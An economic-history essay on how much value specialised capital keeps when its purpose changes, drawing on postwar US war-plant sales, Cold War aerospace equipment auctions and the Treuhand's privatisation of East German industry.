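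Full conversion was more expensive. Texas Eastern expected to spend between $38 million and $61 million on compressors, connecting lines and other equipment, or 27% to 43% of the purchase price. It presumably allowed for this in its bid, and the government still recovered nearly all of the original cost. The government had also earned a good return during the war by charging to carry oil. The pipelines are still in operation, according to the Historical Association.

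The size of the government's loss on Geneva Steel depends heavily on how one measures cost. The government had spent about $200 million on the plant, which made steel plate for West Coast shipyards. Steinmeyer reports that building it in peacetime would have cost $134 million, and that normal depreciation reduced this to $103 million by mid-1946. United States Steel, which had designed and run the plant, bought it for $40 million.

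Geneva's price was 20% of its original cost and 30% of what a new plant would have cost, but 39% of the $103 million left after depreciation. The recovery rate is 39%, because replacement cost allows for an asset's age, and it is close to the 35% average that Kermani and Ma found for bankrupt firms. Expensive wartime construction, equipment that had left the site and ordinary depreciation account for about three-fifths of the gap between Geneva's original cost and its price, so the end of the war explains at most two-fifths. The $103 million is only an estimate, and Utah Education Network's *Geneva Steel Plant* puts the plant's value at more than $144 million, which would make the recovery rate at most 28%.

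Geneva's steel had plenty of civilian uses, but the plant's location suited the military better than it suited a steel company. Besides paying the purchase price, the buyer had to promise to spend $18.6 million on additional facilities. In total, United States Steel was willing to pay nearly $59 million for a steelworks that could compete in peacetime.

The Willow Run plant, near Detroit, had produced 8,685 bombers, according to the Michigan Department of Natural Resources. After the war the government leased it to Kaiser-Frazer, a new car company. TIME described it as a $100 million plant and gave the rent as $500,000 in the first year, rising to $1.2 million a year after 1947. Kaiser-Frazer later bought it for $15.1 million, according to a company press release on the back of the Detroit Public Library's photograph *Kaiser-Frazer factory*. Rent for the full five years of the lease would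 have added only about $5 million.

The 15% figure for Willow Run is rough, because the $100 million may include property that was not part of the sale. According to the Encyclopedia of Detroit, for instance, the University of Michigan bought the airport separately for $1. But other aircraft plants also sold cheaply. Douglas paid 32% of cost for the factory it had operated in Long Beach, California. Aircraft production had grown further beyond its peacetime market than production in any other industry, so the firms best able to use an aircraft plant had little reason to buy another.

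Other industries could use the buildings, but often not all of the space. Willow Run had more than 5 million square feet of floor space. In San Diego, the government divided a large aircraft plant among four buyers, including a baseball club. It leased another large plant, in Chicago, to the Tucker Corporation, a new car company that soon went bankrupt.

Shell-loading plants were even less useful to civilian buyers. Their buildings were usually cheap and poorly constructed, and only the military needed to fill artillery shells. The plants were valued mainly for their land, which appealed to agricultural colleges. Iowa State received its plant free, while Texas A&M paid $2 million.

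The pipelines kept their value because another industry could use almost all of them where they were. Car makers could use Willow Run's floor and roof but had no need for a bomber assembly line, and the colleges could use little apart from the fields. Geneva was an exception, because it went on making steel but still sold for a fifth of its cost.

### Why a useful plant could sell cheaply

A low price can mean that a plant is nearly useless. The government built an aluminium plant at Burlington, New Jersey, where electricity was so expensive that no firm would take the plant after the war, even as a gift. But the rules of the sale and the small number of bidders also lowered prices.

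Officials cared more about jobs and private enterprise than about money. Steinmeyer notes that this made it easy to agree on a price with the large companies that wanted large plants. But Congress also wanted to help small businesses and prevent monopoly, and these goals could exclude the only serious buyers. Two companies dominated the oxygen industry, for example, and the Attorney General refused to let either buy two surplus oxygen plants. Nobody else was interested, so the plants stayed unsold, even though they might have been perfectly good.

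The government received six bids for the Geneva plant, but only United States Steel offered a large cash payment and clearly had the money. Two bidders offered more than $130 million, to be paid over several years, without showing how they would raise it. Colorado Fuel and Iron, an established steelmaker, first asked to lease the plant and have the government spend another $48 million on it. After the government accepted United States Steel's offer, Colorado nearly matched that offer, but proposed to pay $38 million of the price through a thirty-year mortgage. The agency's files contain no reply to Colorado's second proposal.

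Colorado's second offer suggests that $40 million was not far below what another steelmaker would pay, but this is weak evidence because Colorado already knew the price it had to match. TIME's *Steel No, Thanks!* reported that United States Steel had earlier declined to buy or lease the plant, which left the government with two prospective tenants.

A lack of rival bidders did not always produce a very low price. The government had added steelmaking units to the Pennsylvania mills of Carnegie-Illinois, a subsidiary of United States Steel, and no other firm could run them without spending millions more. Carnegie-Illinois still paid $65 million, about 54% of their cost, according to TIME's *Big Steel Buys Again*. The units were most valuable where they stood, and Carnegie-Illinois, which had run them during the war, still wanted them. The government also had some bargaining power in such cases,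 because officials often removed machinery from a company's site when the company offered too little for it, even at considerable expense.

Tax law may have lowered prices as well. The five-year write-off gave companies a reason to build their own plants during the war, and they used those before buying more. In aviation fuel, private firms had spent more than twice as much on expansion as the government. By September 1946, only a few of the units in 24 government-financed refineries were running. The write-off was only one reason companies built, so its effect on prices is hard to separate from that of the general surplus of capacity.

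Later production suggests that some of the cheap plants were quite useful. Geneva operated until 2001, according to the Center for Land Use Interpretation. Kaiser-Frazer built 739,039 cars at Willow Run before moving its shrinking business elsewhere in 1953. If Geneva was really worth $103 million, the low price moved the other $63 million from taxpayers to the shareholders of United States Steel rather than destroying it.

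Garin and Rothbaum compared counties that received a large government-financed plant with counties that had been similar before the war. In the counties with plants, manufacturing employment rose by 30% and average production wages by 10%, and both remained higher through 2000. Plants making metals or vehicles mostly returned to civilian work, and by the Vietnam War their counties depended no more on military orders than the comparison counties did.

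These results show that the plants mattered to the places that got them. They are weaker evidence about the whole country, because some of the workers and businesses might have prospered elsewhere. An earlier study by Taylor Jaworski found that wartime investment produced no lasting growth in manufacturing within the South. Garin and Rothbaum attribute the difference between his findings and theirs partly to method.

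Steinmeyer thought the government could, with little extra effort, have designed and located its war plants so that they were easier to convert to peacetime use. This may be true of some buildings, but the military had reasons for choosing remote sites. Cain and Neumann (1981), in *Planning for Peace*, argue that the government should pursue social aims such as helping small business when it mobilises for war, rather than when it sells the surplus. They add that this makes mobilisation substantially more expensive.

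### Gordon's missing capital

The economist Robert J. Gordon found another sign that private firms made good use of government plants. In *$45 Billion of U.S. Private Investment Has Been Mislaid* (1969), he pointed out that official estimates of private capital largely left out plants that the government owned and private firms operated, while output statistics included the goods those plants produced. As a result, the economy seemed to produce a great deal with surprisingly little capital.

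Gordon estimated that the government spent $45 billion in 1958 prices on such plant and equipment between 1940 and 1965, not counting the small part already in the official figures. It spent roughly five-eighths of that by 1945. The total doesn't show how much the plants were still worth.

Official estimates from 1970 put government-owned, privately operated plant at $50.2 billion in 1945, after depreciation and in 1958 prices, or 22% of all business capital outside farming. By 1950 the figure had fallen to $17.9 billion, partly because firms had bought many of the plants. The statisticians then counted those plants as private capital, but at their sale prices. A steelworks that cost $200 million and sold for $40 million would enter the private capital stock at about $40 million, however much steel it went on to make, so the statistics don't show any bargain the buyer got.

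Gordon later revised the capital figures more thoroughly in *Interpreting the "One Big Wave" in U.S. Long-Term Productivity Growth* (2000). He added government capital that was useful to private industry, including highways, and allowed for firms keeping old equipment longer when they are investing little. Capital fell by 7.4% between 1930 and 1944 in the standard data but rose by 28% in the revised data. War plants account for only part of the difference between the two figures.

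Adding the missing plants makes the capital figures more complete, but counting them at cost assumes that every dollar bought something equally useful. A dollar spent on a shell-loading plant was worth less to civilians than a dollar spent on the Big Inch pipeline. Frederick Dirks of the Federal Reserve wrote in 1946 that the prevailing opinion was that about two-thirds of the government's war plants would not suit postwar production. Factories had also worn out faster than usual, because many ran two or three shifts a day and spare parts were scarce.

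For the country as a whole, the plants' value to civilians was therefore probably more than buyers paid and well below what the government had spent. A narrower estimate would need prices for the machines alone, excluding the buildings and land and unaffected by bargaining. Economists obtained prices of this kind decades later from auctions of aerospace equipment.

### Plants kept for the next war

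An owner who can't find a new use for an asset can also wait for the old use to return. TIME's *Business Finance for Sale* reported that, even during the war, several plants the military had called surplus were back in war production a month later.

As relations with the Soviet Union worsened, the government began to keep more of its plants. Under a law of August 1947, it could sell or lease 178 of them only if it kept the right to take them back in an emergency. In April 1948 President Truman stopped all sales of industrial plants for thirty days, after pressure from Lyndon Johnson, then a congressman. The military used the pause to add 114 plants to the protected list. By early 1949 the reserve included 241 plants and 5,693 machine tools, and the government had taken back most of its ordnance plants. Congress stopped the sale of the synthetic rubber plants and had private firms operate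 them under federal contracts.

After the Korean War began in June 1950, the Army reopened many of the ammunition works it had kept. Even Willow Run, which the government had sold, returned partly to military work. Kaiser assembled 71 military cargo planes there in 1952 and 1953, according to the Encyclopedia of Detroit.

Garin and Rothbaum found that ordnance plants typically kept supplying the military during the Cold War. These plants brought little growth to their regions, but boys who grew up near them earned more as adults. The researchers found no comparable benefit for boys who grew up near plants that converted to civilian work. The ordnance plants, which had the lowest resale value, therefore did the most for people already living nearby, because the military kept buying from them.

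Keeping an ordnance plant risked fairly little money because the government could have sold it for so little. Suppose a plant would sell for $2 million, as the Texas one did, and building another in the next war would cost $20 million. If upkeep is free, keeping the plant saves money on average when the chance of needing it is above 10%. If upkeep costs $200,000 a year for five years, the chance has to be above 15%. This calculation leaves out the value of starting production sooner, which may have mattered more than the money.

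Keeping Geneva idle would have been much harder to justify. The government would have given up $40 million to avoid a possible cost of $134 million, so even with free upkeep, this would have been worthwhile only if the chance of needing the plant was at least about 30%. The country would also have lost the steel that Geneva produced in the meantime.

The government could partly avoid choosing between using a plant and keeping it in reserve by selling it with a right of recall. Texas Eastern paid nearly the full original cost of the pipelines even though the government could take them back in an emergency and return them to carrying oil within ninety days. But by 1949 buyers of restricted plants had to keep them ready to return to war production within thirty days, and some plants sold or leased at reduced prices as a result. By March 1949 the government had sold 100 of the restricted plants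 and leased 38, but it still held 41.

The reserve also depended on the military wanting roughly the same weapons in the next war. Artillery shells changed slowly enough for a plant built in 1942 to still be useful in 1950. The government had also stored thousands of propeller-driven warplanes in the western deserts, but most were obsolete within a few years.

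## Aerospace equipment sold after the Cold War

Military demand fell again half a century after the war plants lost their purpose, which let economists study the prices of machines alone. Ramey and Shapiro obtained confidential sales records from three aerospace plants in southern California that closed in the 1990s. The plants had made aircraft and missiles, and they sold everything from 75-foot cutting machines to cafeteria chairs. The records cover more than 20,000 lots, which about 1,200 buyers bought for $18.7 million.

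The Defense Department had been the aerospace industry's main customer, taking 60% of its shipments in 1987. Adjusted for inflation, the department's purchases of aerospace equipment more than tripled between 1977 and 1988, then fell back to their 1977 level by 1995. The Los Angeles Times' *Cold War Holds a Fire Sale* (1991) described the early stages of the slump. One company decided that the electronic equipment in its California factory wasn't worth hauling to its New York headquarters. An auctioneer said that $800,000 machines were sometimes selling for $50,000.

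Stories like these don't show how much of the loss came from the slump. A machine that cost $800,000 might have been thirty years old, in which case it would have lost most of its value anyway. Ramey and Shapiro wanted to separate the value a machine loses through ordinary ageing from the value it loses when its owner has to sell it.

### Why the closures make a clean test

Prices of used equipment are usually hard to interpret. Owners tend to keep their good machines and sell the bad ones, so buyers are suspicious and offer less. Companies also tend to close their worst plants first. If a plant closes because its methods are out of date, its machines would have lost value even if they had stayed in place.

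The end of the Cold War avoids most of these problems. Demand fell because the government wanted fewer warplanes and missiles, for political reasons unrelated to the condition of any particular machine. The three plants were among the last that their owners closed, so they were probably not the worst, and they sold all their equipment. People in the industry told Ramey and Shapiro that aerospace machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, had changed little. The main advance was computer control, which owners could add to an old machine. The plants therefore went through a goal change with hardly any technology change.

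### Separating age from displacement

For one of the plants, the owner supplied the original price and purchase date of almost every item that sold for $10,000 or more. This gave Ramey and Shapiro 129 lots. They used 127 in their main analysis, leaving out two huge structures that were expensive to take apart and sold for about 96% less than their replacement cost.

In their model, a machine loses value in two steps. Ageing reduces the price of a new machine to the replacement cost of a used one. The sale price then falls short of the replacement cost by a discount that depends on the type of machine:

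sale price = replacement cost × (1 − discount)

replacement cost = price of a new machine today × e^−(0.090 × age − 0.0013 × age²)

The squared term accounts for machines losing value more slowly as they age. The yearly loss is 8.8% for a one-year-old machine and 1.5% for a thirty-year-old one. The full equation also contains a constant of less than $2,000 and an extra discount for rebuilt machines.

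Ramey and Shapiro estimated the ageing rate and the discounts together from the sale prices. They could tell the two apart because ageing lowers an old machine's price by a larger percentage than a new one's, while the discount lowers both by the same percentage. Age can't explain why a nearly new machine would sell for a third of its cost.

For a ten-year-old machine tool that has never been rebuilt and would cost $400,000 new, the expression in brackets comes to 0.77. Since e^−0.77 is about 0.463, the replacement cost is about $185,000. The discount for machine tools is 63%, which leaves a sale price of about $69,000. The owner has lost about $215,000 to ageing and another $116,000 by having to sell.

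| Type of equipment | Lots | Discount | Price per dollar of replacement cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forklifts and loaders | 6 | 42% | 58 cents |
| Machine tools | 99 | 63% | 37 cents |
| Measuring instruments | 7 | 63% | 37 cents |
| Miscellaneous, such as ovens and computers | 8 | 69% | 31 cents |
| Gantry profilers | 7 | 84% | 16 cents |

Across all 127 lots, the plant received 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost. This is lower than the figure for machine tools because it weights equipment by value, and some of the most expensive machines sold for a very small share of their replacement cost.

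The gantry profilers were the most specialised machines in the analysis. They could move large sections of a wing or fuselage into position for cutting, and few firms outside aerospace needed that. Ramey and Shapiro cite a newspaper report of one such machine that cost $5 million new and sold at auction for $2,500. The forklifts were the least specialised, although they were unusually large because they had to carry parts of a fuselage. The forklift estimate rests on only six lots, so the discount could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 67%, but even 67% is well below the discount on profilers.

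Rebuilt machines sold for a share of their replacement cost about 11 percentage points lower than that of similar machines that had not been rebuilt, even though the calculation leaves out the cost of rebuilding. Buyers may have taken a rebuild as a sign of heavy wear, or of changes that suited only the previous owner.

The estimated ageing rate averages 4.9% a year, within the 3.5% to 7.5% range that earlier studies of used machinery imply. This makes it less likely that ageing actually caused the discounts.

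The discounts may still reflect an unusually bad time to sell. Kermani and Ma offer a partial check, because their bankruptcy appraisals date from 2000 onwards. They report a recovery rate of 32% for machinery and equipment in the aircraft industry, close to the 28% from the California plant and to their average for all industries. Bankruptcy could also lower these values, but the similarity suggests that the slump of the 1990s was not the main reason for the low prices. Economists had little evidence on recovery rates before such measurements existed, and Kermani and Ma list models that put the rate anywhere from 10% to nearly 100%.

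### Who bought the machines

Aerospace firms bought 24% of the equipment by value across the three plants. They accounted for 0.78% of the country's spending on new equipment, and their share of these sales would have been closer to that if the machines had been equally useful to everyone. Other metalworking and machinery firms bought 28%, and machinery dealers bought 23%. The dealers probably resold some of theirs to aerospace firms, so the 24% is likely too low.

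Still, most of the equipment left the industry, and more than a third of it left California. The auctions benefited from buyers in regions that were doing better. The Associated Press reported in *Cold War Castoffs General Dynamics Sells Convair Division Assets* that more than a thousand buyers came from around the world when the aerospace company General Dynamics closed its Convair plant in San Diego in 1995. The head of the auction firm recalled that in the 1980s, buyers from the coasts had travelled to the Midwest to buy machines from failed factories. Now many buyers were coming from the Midwest to the coasts. There would have been far fewer buyers if the slump had hit every region and industry at once.

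Ramey and Shapiro estimate that aerospace firms also paid 40% more than outsiders for comparable equipment, and 57% more for machine tools. The premium was about 100% for a new machine tool, shrank with age, and was gone by about thirty years.

The 28-cent average therefore combines two prices. Aerospace firms bought about half of the 127 lots by value. If they and the outsiders bought a similar mix of equipment, a 40% premium means that aerospace firms paid about 34 cents per dollar of replacement cost and outsiders about 24 cents. The 24-cent price is the better measure of the recovery rate for equipment put to a new use.

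Perhaps more surprisingly, firms that would use a machine exactly as before still paid only about 34 cents for each dollar it would normally be worth. One reason is that these firms were in the same slump and had spare machines themselves. Another is that buyers also paid for transport, installation and usually a 10% fee to the auctioneer, so the machines were worth somewhat more to them than the sale prices.

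### The features outsiders didn't need

Ramey and Shapiro trace the gap between insiders and outsiders to features the new owner has no use for, like the showers in the economics department's former motel. Aerospace machine tools were bigger and more powerful than most because they had to handle large pieces of metal. The industry also needed great precision. One of the plants had a measuring machine that could check parts to within a ten-thousandth of an inch, and a dealer bought it at a large discount.

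Their clearest example is a wind tunnel that could produce winds of up to 270 miles an hour. A company outside aerospace bought it and rented it out for $900 an hour. Its customers included designers of bicycle helmets and architects studying how air would flow between their buildings. Most of them needed only gentle winds. The tunnel's high-speed capacity had been expensive to build, but it was worth nothing to these customers, and the owner couldn't sell it separately.

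A machine's specificity can also fall after its owner buys it. Some of the plant's equipment was nearly fifty years old but sold for a large fraction of its inflation-adjusted original price. Ramey and Shapiro suspected an error and checked the records. They learned that only aircraft makers had used these types of machine at first, but other manufacturers had adopted them later. By the 1990s nobody made them anymore, so buyers were willing to pay a lot. These were also the machines the plant had kept, since it had presumably scrapped less useful ones long before. Nobody in the 1940s could have relied on this outcome.

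### Thin markets and patient sellers

Even a machine that suits another firm perfectly is worth little if the seller can't find that firm. In a *thin* market, which has few potential buyers, the seller has to advertise, show the machine, negotiate and wait for the buyer to raise the money. A public auction is much quicker, but the firm that would have paid the most may not be there.

The plant whose owner supplied the original prices spent four months negotiating private sales with 22 buyers, then auctioned everything else in about a week. Aerospace firms accounted for 67% of the value of the private sales, but bought only 10% at the public auctions of all three plants. Private buyers paid 55% more than auction buyers for comparable equipment, partly because so many of them were aerospace firms. When Ramey and Shapiro estimated the two effects together, the premium was 29% for selling to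 an aerospace firm and 25% for selling privately, though the second figure is too imprecise to rule out zero.

The choice of method depended on how long the owner could wait:

| | Patient seller | Indebted seller |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's finances | Plenty of cash | Heavy debts and low bond ratings |
| Method of sale | Private sale, then auction | Auctions only |
| Share of sales value bought by aerospace firms | 32% | 4.6% |

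The two plants seem to have had similar equipment, so Ramey and Shapiro attribute the difference to the indebted seller's impatience. This is plausible, but they compared only two plants. They had no original prices for the indebted seller's machines, so they couldn't measure how much it lost by hurrying. The 28-cent average comes from the patient seller, and the indebted one probably did worse.

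Commercial aircraft provide a larger test. Airliners nearly always remain airliners after a sale, so a low price is unlikely to reflect the cost of converting them to another use. *The Role of Trading Frictions in Real Asset Markets* (Gavazza, 2011) compared common types of aircraft with rare ones. When there were 10% more aircraft of a given type, the average price was 2.7% higher and airlines used each aircraft 1.9% more. Airlines kept rare aircraft longer, even when they had little use for them, because these aircraft were hard to sell. In the year to April 2003, only 21 used Boeing 747s changed hands worldwide.

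Todd Pulvino studied 467 aircraft sales in *Do Asset Fire Sales Exist?* (1998). During recessions, banks and leasing companies bought aircraft at 30% below the average market price, about twice the discount that other airlines got. When the airline industry was growing, there was no discount. Ramey and Shapiro asked Pulvino to fit a model like theirs to 391 of his sales from a period of growth, and the discount was about 3%, too small to distinguish from zero. Much of the loss in the California plants therefore came from selling specialised machines while their own industry was shrinking, rather than from resale itself.

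A desperate seller may also have worse goods to sell. *Decomposing Fire Sale Discounts* (Franks, Seth and colleagues, 2021) found that neglected maintenance explained half of the discount on aircraft sold by airlines in financial trouble. It found no evidence that the aircraft went to less productive users, and concluded that earlier work probably overstated the harm from forced sales. Neglect was probably less important at the California plants, since people in the industry said that aerospace firms looked after their equipment. But nobody compared the condition of the indebted seller's machines with the patient seller's.

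An asset's sale price is only indirect evidence of whether anyone puts it to good use afterwards. Bernstein, Colonnelli and Iverson (2019), in *Asset Allocation in Bankruptcy*, measured use directly by tracking the premises of 28,000 bankrupt American firms. Courts assign bankruptcy cases to judges at random, and some judges are readier than others to order that a firm close and sell everything, so the study could compare similar firms whose fates differed largely by luck. Five years later, the premises of firms forced to close were 17.4% less likely to be occupied than those of firms allowed to reorganise. The gap was more than 30% where few local businesses could use the premises, and there was no gap where many could. A thin market therefore leaves useful buildings empty as well as lowering their price. The effect may be smaller for machines, which can be moved to a buyer.

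### The cost of waiting

The discounts leave out the years when the machines were little used before they were sold. At the patient seller's plant, output and employment fell by about 75% over four years before the company decided to close it. The sales began about 13 months after that decision, and production kept falling until then. The indebted seller's plant also declined for years before closing.

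In an earlier slump, one of the plants kept its equipment through almost a decade of very low output. Ramey and Shapiro think this may have been sensible. An owner who can sell for so little risks little by waiting, as with the ordnance plants that the government kept. At 28 cents on the dollar, selling makes sense only if the chance of needing the machine again is below 28%, leaving aside upkeep, interest and further ageing.

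Workers' earnings fell much less than the machines' value did. Ramey and Shapiro cite research by Robert Schoeni and colleagues at RAND, who followed people employed in California's aerospace industry in early 1989. Those who left their firms but stayed in work in California earned 4% to 5% less on average, although a quarter of them lost 15% or more. These figures omit people who left the state, and the average covers only those who had a job in every quarter. Even so, the true average loss was probably far below the machines' 72%.

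The buildings sold worst. None of those at the two fully closed plants had sold. In plants more than 25 years old, removing asbestos and meeting other environmental standards often costs more than a buyer would pay, so many owners demolish the buildings. Such a building is a liability, although the land under it may still be valuable. At Convair, the company planned to demolish the buildings and return the harbour-front site to the Port of San Diego.

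Owners can reduce such losses by buying equipment that is easier to adapt. One car plant, for example, paid 10% to 15% extra for reconfigurable machine tools. By Ramey and Shapiro's estimates, an ordinary machine tool loses about 62% of its value if resold as soon as it arrives. If flexibility prevented that entire loss, it would be worth a 10% premium when the chance of an early change was above 16%, and a 15% premium when the chance was above 24%. If it prevented only half the loss, those thresholds would double.

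This calculation is generous to flexible tools. Ramey and Shapiro report what the company paid but not how adaptable the tools were. They may have been easy to switch from one car part to another but of little use to a firm that made something else.

### What became of the wind tunnel

The wind tunnel shows that selling an asset to a less demanding user can keep it available for its original purpose. The tunnel is almost certainly the one beside San Diego's airport, which opened in 1947 and has the same top speed. A private company took it over in 1994, according to the San Diego Air & Space Museum, which has owned it since 2006.

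The tunnel had been due for demolition in the 1990s. Engineers had expected since the 1980s that computer simulations would do most of its work more cheaply. But aircraft designers still wanted to check the simulations in moving air, and a tunnel could produce many measurements quickly once a model was in place. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that sports brought in about a quarter of the tunnel's business and odd jobs, such as testing an artificial pine tree designed to disguise a phone mast, brought in another quarter. Aerospace and aviation were still its main business. The helmet designers and architects of the 1990s had paid only for tests at low wind speeds, but their money had helped keep the tunnel open for the aircraft makers.

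## East German industry in 1990

East Germany's factories lost the system that had obliged people to buy from them, whereas the California aerospace plants lost one large customer. For forty years, officials of the German Democratic Republic (GDR) had built up the country's capital for a population that had little say in what that capital produced. On 1 July 1990, East Germans received West German money and could spend it on West German goods. East German industrial output fell by 35% that month.

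People still wanted cars, cameras and cheese, but planners no longer decided which ones they got. The change of goal was therefore less complete than the one that emptied America's shell-loading plants. Western factories also made many of the same goods better and with fewer workers, so some of the change was technological.

### What the planners counted

The ruling party set priorities, and the State Planning Commission turned them into production targets and allocated money, machinery and materials. By 1985 the state had grouped industry into 214 conglomerates, called *Kombinate*. Shoppers at home had little choice but to buy what the shops stocked, and politicians negotiated the prices of goods sold to the Soviet Union and its allies. Customers in Western and developing countries could buy elsewhere, so *East Germany In From the Cold* (Akerlof, Rose and colleagues, 1991) treats the prices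 they paid as the best guide to what East German goods were worth.

The official value of a factory started from what it had cost to build, in prices that the state set. Two camera factories that had cost the same therefore had the same value, even if only one made cameras that people wanted. The prices also included taxes, profits and interest, which, after subtracting subsidies, made up 59.2% of value added in industry (a firm's sales minus what it pays other firms for inputs). When one state enterprise sold a machine to another, these amounts became part of the machine's recorded cost. Land, by contrast, had hardly any value in the statistics.

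East Germany's last official figures showed fixed assets of 1,745 billion East German marks, including 1,250 billion in production, according to a 1995 article in the journal Zwie-Gespräch that defended the figures. Much of the equipment was old. In 1990, a speaker told the Volkskammer, the East German parliament, that industry had written off 63% of the value of its equipment, compared with 47% or 48% in West Germany.

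The leadership had a less flattering account. In October 1989 the party's new leader, Egon Krenz, asked senior economic officials for a frank report on the state of the economy. The report stayed secret until the second half of 1990, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The opposition groups that began discussing the future of state property in the winter of 1989–90 did not know about it.

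### Less than five months' notice

In the last three months of 1989, 350,000 people left the GDR for West Germany, according to *Ausgewählte Aspekte zur Treuhandanstalt* (2019), a paper from the German parliament's research service. Demonstrators in January 1990 warned that if the Deutsche Mark (DM) did not come to them, they would go to it. On 6 February the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, offered a currency union, which took effect on 1 July. Its treaty converted wages at one GDR mark to one DM and removed the barriers to trade.

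By December 1990, East Germany was producing less than half as many goods as in 1989. Output of bicycles was 37% of its level a year earlier, pasta 27% and cement 21%. Output fell in every major branch of industry. By February 1991, about 30% of the workforce was unemployed or on short time, and most of those on short time worked roughly half their normal hours.

Shoppers had switched to Western goods in large numbers. A survey of East German grocery stores in September 1990 found that local products made up 65% of margarine sales but only 12% of fresh cheese and 6% of chocolate. Some local products were poor. East German cabbages, for example, allegedly had more worms than Western ones. But Akerlof and colleagues report that, according to many observers, people shunned good local products too.

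Shops also influenced what people could choose. The historian Dierk Hoffmann quotes a reader's letter to an East German newspaper in November 1990, which complained that local goods had been removed from the shops to stop them competing on price. One letter is weak evidence, but low sales do not prove that every customer had compared an East German cheese with a Western one and preferred the Western one.

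Meanwhile, East Germans were deciding who should own the factories. In February the Round Table, where the government met opposition groups, proposed a trust that would give every citizen an equal share certificate in the "people's property". In March the government created the trust, the *Treuhandanstalt* or Treuhand, but without the certificates. In June the first freely elected parliament told the Treuhand to privatise the firms as quickly and fully as possible. When currency union began, the Treuhand took over about 8,000 firms with around four million workers.

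### From DM 600 billion to a deficit

Detlev Rohwedder, the head of the Treuhand, valued its firms at about DM 600 billion in a lecture in Vienna in October 1990, according to a government answer published by the Bundestag, the German parliament. The Bundestag's research service traces the estimate to a GDR yearbook that put industrial assets at 1,200 billion GDR marks. The Treuhand closed at the end of 1994 with a deficit of DM 256 billion.

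| Measure | Date | Billions |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial assets in GDR statistics | Before currency union | 1,200 GDR marks |
| Rohwedder's estimate | October 1990 | DM 600 |
| Assets in the Treuhand's opening accounts | 1 July 1990 | DM 114 |
| Opening accounts after debts and other obligations | 1 July 1990 | DM −209 |
| Deficit at closing | End of 1994 | DM −256 |

Rohwedder's estimate of DM 600 billion is half the yearbook figure of 1,200 billion GDR marks, so it apparently assumes that two GDR marks were worth one DM. But the planners had charged firms 4.4 GDR marks for each DM of Western imports, and at that rate the yearbook figure would be about DM 270 billion. Even before anyone had inspected a factory, more than half of the estimate therefore depended on the choice of exchange rate.

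The Bundestag's *Erfassung des Vermögens der DDR* (1993), another government answer, explains the opening accounts, which valued the Treuhand's assets at DM 114 billion, including about DM 15 billion of farmland and forest. The accountants set DM 283 billion of burdens against these assets: the firms' old debts, environmental clean-up, expected operating losses, payments to dismissed workers and claims by former owners. Further obligations under the unification treaty brought the shortfall to DM 209 billion. The accounts describe the Treuhand's position on the first day of currency union, but the accountants prepared them later, when they knew much more about the collapse.

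*Closing the Treuhandanstalt*, from German History in Documents and Images, puts the revenue from privatisation at about DM 67 billion. That is 11% of Rohwedder's estimate, 25% of the estimate at the planners' import rate and 59% of the assets in the opening accounts. These percentages are not strictly recovery rates, because nobody had reliable prices for equivalent used factories and many buyers kept making the same products.

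The Treuhand spent several times what it earned. *Treuhandanstalt und Wirtschaftsumbau* (2020), a chart from Germany's civic education agency, the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung, lists DM 150 billion for restructuring firms, DM 78 billion for old debts, DM 44 billion for environmental costs and DM 60 billion for other purposes. These total DM 332 billion. With revenue of about DM 70 billion, the loss was about DM 262 billion, close to the official deficit.

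Paying a firm's old debts moved money from taxpayers to creditors without destroying any capital. Those debts also did not reliably show whether an investment had failed, since interest in the GDR was largely a way for the state to take money from its firms. Clean-up, by contrast, was a real cost of past production that planners had left out of their asset values. In some areas the soil was so polluted that even earthworms had died out. The opening accounts set aside about DM 30 billion for clean-up, which the Bundestag's *Beseitigung von ökologischen Altlasten* (1993) describes as a provision rather than actual spending.

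The Treuhand also gave buyers cash and investment grants, cancelled firms' debts and took over environmental liabilities. This help often exceeded the sale price (Mergele, Hennicke and Lubczyk, *The Big Sell*, 2023), which meant the state was paying the buyer to take the firm.

### Which firms could cover their running costs

For each Kombinat that exported to Western or developing countries, the planners recorded how many GDR marks it spent to earn one DM. These were the only figures they kept that showed what buyers with a choice would pay. Akerlof and colleagues obtained the 1989 figures for 116 Kombinate, which made up almost all of industry. The average was 3.73 marks per DM.

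These figures included charges that would disappear after currency union and left out costs that would begin with it. Akerlof and colleagues therefore adjusted them to estimate each firm's running costs in October 1990. They used the GDR's input-output table, which records what each industry buys from the others, so that savings in one industry also lowered the estimated costs of industries that bought from it.

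| Adjustment | Change, as share of 1989 cost |
|---|---|
| Remove the old taxes, profits and interest, and add West German social insurance | −36.1% |
| Remove half of depreciation, leaving enough for urgent repairs | −4.8% |
| Use the new, lower prices of imported inputs | −19.7% |
| Raise pay to make up for workers' higher deductions | +2.4% |
| Add the other pay rises up to October 1990 | +7.6% |
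| Total | −50.6% |

Halving the average cost of 3.73 gives about DM 1.84 for each DM earned. Akerlof and colleagues called a Kombinat viable if its cost per DM earned was below DM 1, so that sales at world prices would cover wages, materials and other running costs. It might still earn too little to replace its machines. Even by this test, viable Kombinate employed only 8.2% of industrial workers.

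The East German government had been much more optimistic. According to a forecast presented to the Volkskammer in 1990, 32% of firms would be profitable, 54% would lose money but be worth restructuring, and 14% would be at risk of bankruptcy.

The 8.2% estimate assumed that firms would not improve. One survey suggested that about 18% of industrial workers were not needed for production, so many firms could have cut costs without new machines. A Kombinat with a poor average could also contain a good factory. The Zeiss conglomerate's precision instruments business spent 2.37 marks to earn one DM, while Pentacon, its camera maker, spent 7.04. The Treuhand said that Pentacon lost money on every camera, and closed it within months of currency union.

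A factory that cannot cover its running costs can have a negative value. Akerlof and colleagues give this formula for a piece of capital that needs a fixed number of workers:

value = (q − wl) / (δ + r)

Here q is the value of what the machine produces in a year, w is the yearly wage, l is the number of workers, δ is the depreciation rate and r is the interest rate. Suppose a machine produces DM 100,000 a year after the cost of materials, needs four workers, and both rates are 10%. If each worker earns DM 15,000, the machine makes DM 40,000 a year and is worth DM 200,000. If each earns DM 30,000 and nothing else changes, it loses DM 20,000 a year and is worth minus DM 100,000.

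A buyer who was free to close a factory would never value it below zero, because scrapping the machinery would be cheaper. Akerlof and colleagues thought that the Treuhand could easily have sold most of its firms for scrap or land. But the Treuhand wanted buyers to keep the workers. It refused some buyers who wanted only the land, sold several firms for one Deutsche Mark each in return for job guarantees, and accepted the third-highest bid for a cigarette company because the bidder promised to move some production from the West.

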